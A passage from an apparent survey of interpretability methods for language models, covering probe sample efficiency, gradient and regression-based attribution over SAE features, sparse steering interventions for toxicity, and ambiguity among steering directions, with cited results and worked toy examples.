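| Dimensions kept | Cosine with the true direction, ten labels per class | Labels per class for a cosine of 0.9 |
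|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.45 | 170 |
| 128 | 0.89 | 11 |
| 47 | 0.96 | 4 |
| 23 | 0.98 | 2 |

Finding the subspace needs no labels, because the capacity matrix does not involve the concept. The saving will be smaller if the sensitive directions are also the noisiest. The last two rows apply only if every text shares the same sensitive subspace.

The subspace may also miss part of the true direction. If its 128 dimensions contain only half of that direction's squared length, ten labels per class give a cosine of 0.58, and more labels can't raise it above 0.71. With more than about 30 labels per class, the unrestricted estimate would be better.

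Shafran and Geva trained their probes on 243 positive and 243 neutral texts per concept and did not try smaller sets, so their results don't test the prediction that restricted probes need fewer examples. A direct test would train restricted and unrestricted probes on 5, 10, 20 and 40 examples per class and compare how well each steers the model.

### Attribution over SAE features

Gradients can also narrow down a dictionary of SAE features. Attribution estimates a feature's effect by multiplying the gradient along its direction by the change in its strength between two inputs. The table shows this estimate for the toy model with all the extra axes, using the class averages as the two inputs.

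| Axis | Gradient | Difference between class averages | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| u | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| v, the formatting cue | 0 | 1.6 | 0 |
| t, which never varies | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| b, a tendency to answer "positive" | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Only u has both a gradient and a difference between the classes. The removal experiments by Tiwari and colleagues, described earlier, are consistent with needing both.

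With few labels, the differences in the third column are noisy. If a feature has variance 1 and no relation to the label, the difference between its averages over two groups of twenty examples has a standard deviation of 0.32. Among 16,384 such features, the largest difference is typically about 1.3. Among the 50 with the largest gradients, the largest difference is about 0.8, so a true difference of 2 is easier to recognise.

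A gradient describes only the effect of small changes, so it can be zero even when a large change would affect the output. Suppose the output equals u up to a limit of 1. At u = 3 the gradient is zero, but lowering u to −1 changes the output by −2. Integrated gradients averages the gradient over the path between the two values of u. Here the average is 0.5, and multiplying it by the change in u, −4, gives the correct output change of −2.

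Sparse feature circuits (Marks et al., 2025) use such estimates to find the SAE features behind a behaviour and the links between them. In a related procedure called SHIFT, a person inspects the selected features, and the researchers remove those irrelevant to the task.

#### Replacing gradients with a regression

*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) introduces CircuitLasso, a method designed to avoid the computation that gradients and interventions require. It records activations in ordinary runs and uses the Lasso to predict each component from earlier ones. Another regression predicts the label from the features of one layer.

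They tested it on 17 tasks from a benchmark of transformers with known circuits. An error is a missing or extra link between components.

| Method | Average errors | Average time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| CircuitLasso | 3.16 | 16.3 |
| Attribution with gradients at one point | 3.61 | 33.7 |
| Attribution with integrated gradients | 2.98 | 49.1 |

CircuitLasso was almost as accurate as the best gradient method and took a third of the time. But its regression used both the original prompts and versions that the benchmark's designers had altered to change the answer. Some of the variation in its data therefore came from interventions on the input, which may have made the true links easier to find than in ordinary text.

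The risk of confusing correlation with influence is greater with SAE features. Yin and colleagues applied the method to GPT-2 small with 8,551 sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical and 32,768 features per layer. One link connected a feature for hunger and thirst to a feature for words ending in "-self". They consider this link spurious and suggest that the two concepts often occur in the same sentences. They also warn against reading the regression weights as exact causal effects.

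Their second test used classifiers that predict a person's profession from the SAE features of a biography. Gender and profession were linked in the training data but not in the test data. The researchers ranked features by their regression weights, removed the ones that looked related to gender, and in some runs retrained the classifier. The table gives test accuracy.

| Method | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
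|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 61.9% | 69.6% | 70.8% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 72.8% | 77.1% |
| CircuitLasso | 90.5% | 77.5% | 81.5% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1% | 94.2% | 96.0% |
| CircuitLasso with retraining | 94.2% | 95.1% | 96.9% |

For Gemma-2-9B with retraining, CircuitLasso took 125 seconds and SHIFT took 1,056, not counting the time a person spent interpreting features. This task suits regression because the output came from a linear classifier trained on the features, and the classifier's weights show directly which features it uses. The result is weaker evidence of how well regression finds the features that a language model itself relies on.

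The regressions between layers need text but no labels. The final regression needs no labels either if it predicts the model's own output margin, though the limits described earlier apply.

### Learning sparse interventions from small samples

A researcher can also train an intervention and penalise the number of activations it changes, instead of ranking existing features. In *End-to-end Learning of Sparse Interventions on Activations to Steer Generation*, Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues (2025) did this with 32 toxic and 32 non-toxic sentences, which did not have to be paired.

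LinEAS replaces each selected activation value z with ωz + b. The training objective compares the distribution of each value on the altered toxic sentences with its distribution on the non-toxic ones. It sums the differences over all the chosen layers, so the gradient reflects how a change in one layer affects later ones. A penalty on |ω − 1| and |b| keeps most values unchanged, and a second penalty favours leaving whole layers unchanged.

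The table shows the results without the penalties for two of the four models. The layer-by-layer method fits similar changes to each layer without accounting for later layers.

| | Qwen-7B: toxic replies to difficult prompts | Qwen-7B: general knowledge score | Gemma-2-2B: toxic replies to difficult prompts | Gemma-2-2B: general knowledge score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 25.2% | 74.3% | 13.4% | 53.0% |
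| Layer-by-layer method | 16.0% | 73.6% | 7.8% | 52.4% |
| LinEAS | 15.4% | 73.6% | 4.0% | 52.2% |

Training through the whole model clearly helped in Gemma but hardly at all in Qwen. On a third model, DeepSeek-7B, the layer-by-layer method did slightly better.

With the penalties, LinEAS achieved a similar reduction in toxicity while changing only about 1% of the activation values in Qwen-7B. The general knowledge score also improved. This shows that a small set of changes can be enough, but not that the method found the values responsible for toxicity. It chose about 1,000 values using 64 sentences, and many other selections might work equally well. As a rough comparison, Wainwright's formula suggests that 64 examples can identify about two relevant variables among 100,000.

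The objective also doesn't measure how toxic the model's replies are. It only makes the activations on toxic sentences resemble those on non-toxic ones, so it will copy any other difference between the two sets, such as a difference in topic.

In *Causal Activation Steering via Sparse Mediation*, Doan, Le and Nguyen (2026) trained a steering vector and a mask directly on the model's preference between two replies. The mask selects which coordinates to change. They used 320 to 700 training examples for each of four behaviours, including power-seeking. On a scale from 1 to 4, the masked vectors for power-seeking scored 2.86 to 2.87, compared with 2.94 for an unmasked vector.

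The study describes the selected coordinates as mediators, meaning that the behaviour passes through them, and says that 10 to 30% of the coordinates are enough. But in a comparison of settings that should have left 30%, 20% and 10% active, the trained masks left 32 to 34% active in every case.

The main evidence for mediation is that a mask covering 26.7% of the coordinates captured 94.3% of the change in activations one layer later. Much of this would happen with any mask, because a change to a coordinate in layer 15 carries over to layer 16 unless that layer cancels it. The random comparison is also unclear, because a random set of the same size captured 51.2%, about twice what it would if the measure were a simple share of the total. A better test would steer with random masks of equal size and vector length and compare the effects on behaviour.

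### Regression on randomised perturbations

The Lasso's difficulties with correlated features come from using ordinary text, where related features occur together. An experimenter can avoid them by changing the features at random:

1. Choose a prompt and a list of candidate features.
2. Draw an independent random amount for each feature.
3. Add each feature's direction to the activation, multiplied by its amount, and record the change in the output margin.
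4. Repeat many times, and use the Lasso to predict the change in the margin from the random amounts.

Because the amounts are independent, the design satisfies the incoherence condition even if the features often occur together in text. In the earlier example with features A, B and C, the Lasso could not select exactly A and B because C was correlated with both. If the experimenter varies all three independently, C has no relation to the output, and with enough runs the Lasso selects only A and B at a suitable penalty. In the toy model, v drops out for the same reason. The samples are now runs of the model, so the 103 samples that Wainwright's formula requires for five relevant features among 16,384 would need no labels.

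However, independence does not make the effects sparse. Suppose the output depends on a single feature direction in a space of 4,096 dimensions. Each of the other 16,383 features overlaps with it, typically by 1/64. If the experimenter changes all the features by similar amounts, these overlaps together cause about four times as much variance in the margin as the relevant feature does. With 500 runs, the relevant feature would still stand out. Its estimated effect would be about 1, while the largest estimate due to chance would be about 0.4.

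For small perturbations, the regression estimates the same effects as the gradient, which takes only one backward pass to compute. The regression is useful when the perturbations are large, or when the outcome has no gradient, such as a grader's verdict on a whole reply. It has the same weakness as the gradient, because adding t at random would change the margin even though ordinary text never adds t.

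Removing features at random solves that problem. The experimenter switches off a random half of the features that are active on the prompt and records the effect on the margin. A feature that is always zero, like t, can't have an effect. If 50 features are active and five matter, the formula gives about 44 runs. ContextCite, which traces a model's reply to its sources, applies the same idea to text. It removes random sentences from the context and fits a sparse regression to the probability of the reply.

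These run counts are theoretical, and redundancy could make them wrong, because a linear regression does not capture effects that depend on which other features are present. The regression also can't separate u from b, since both affect the output. But it leaves perhaps five candidate features instead of 16,384, and a few dozen labels may be enough to choose among them.

### Several directions with the same effect

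Different directions can have identical effects on the output. In the original toy model, adding either (1, 0) or (1, 3) raises the margin by 1, although the cosine similarity between the two vectors is only 0.32. Two researchers could therefore report very different steering vectors that work equally well. This may explain why Braun's differing vectors gave similar results.

The ambiguity is large in a real model. To first order, two vectors change the margin equally on a prompt if their difference is orthogonal to the gradient. Forty prompts give at most 40 such conditions on 4,096 unknowns, the same shortage as with 40 labels. Adding prompts requires no extra labels, but it helps only if their gradients point in new directions. The parts of the vector that barely affect the output stay undetermined however many prompts the researcher uses.

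A different kind of ambiguity arises when the model actually uses several directions. Doan and colleagues cite refusal as a well-known example. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues reported that a single direction controls whether a model refuses a request. In 2025, Wollschläger and colleagues found several independent directions that control refusal, as well as cones, which are sets of directions whose positive mixtures also control it.

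When a model uses different directions for the same concept in different contexts, the concept's causal direction is better described as a subspace. Suppose a model stores and reads a concept along u₁ in English text and along a perpendicular direction, u₂, in French. The mean difference over equal numbers of English and French examples points halfway between them. Moving the activations one unit along it changes the margin by 0.71 in each language, compared with 1 along that language's own axis. Removing the mean difference leaves half of the gap between the classes, while removing both axes closes it. A researcher who tested only the mean difference might wrongly conclude that the model relies only partly on the concept.

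Estimating a separate direction for each language, topic or prompt format can reveal whether the model uses different directions for them. If the estimates differ by more than sampling error would explain, the researcher can remove the directions one after another and see whether the effect on held-out prompts keeps growing. But if forty labels are split evenly among four groups, each direction would be estimated from only five positive and five negative examples. In the earlier example with 2,000 dimensions, two such estimates of the same direction would have an expected cosine of only about 0.11, so a low cosine between groups would not show that the model uses different directions.
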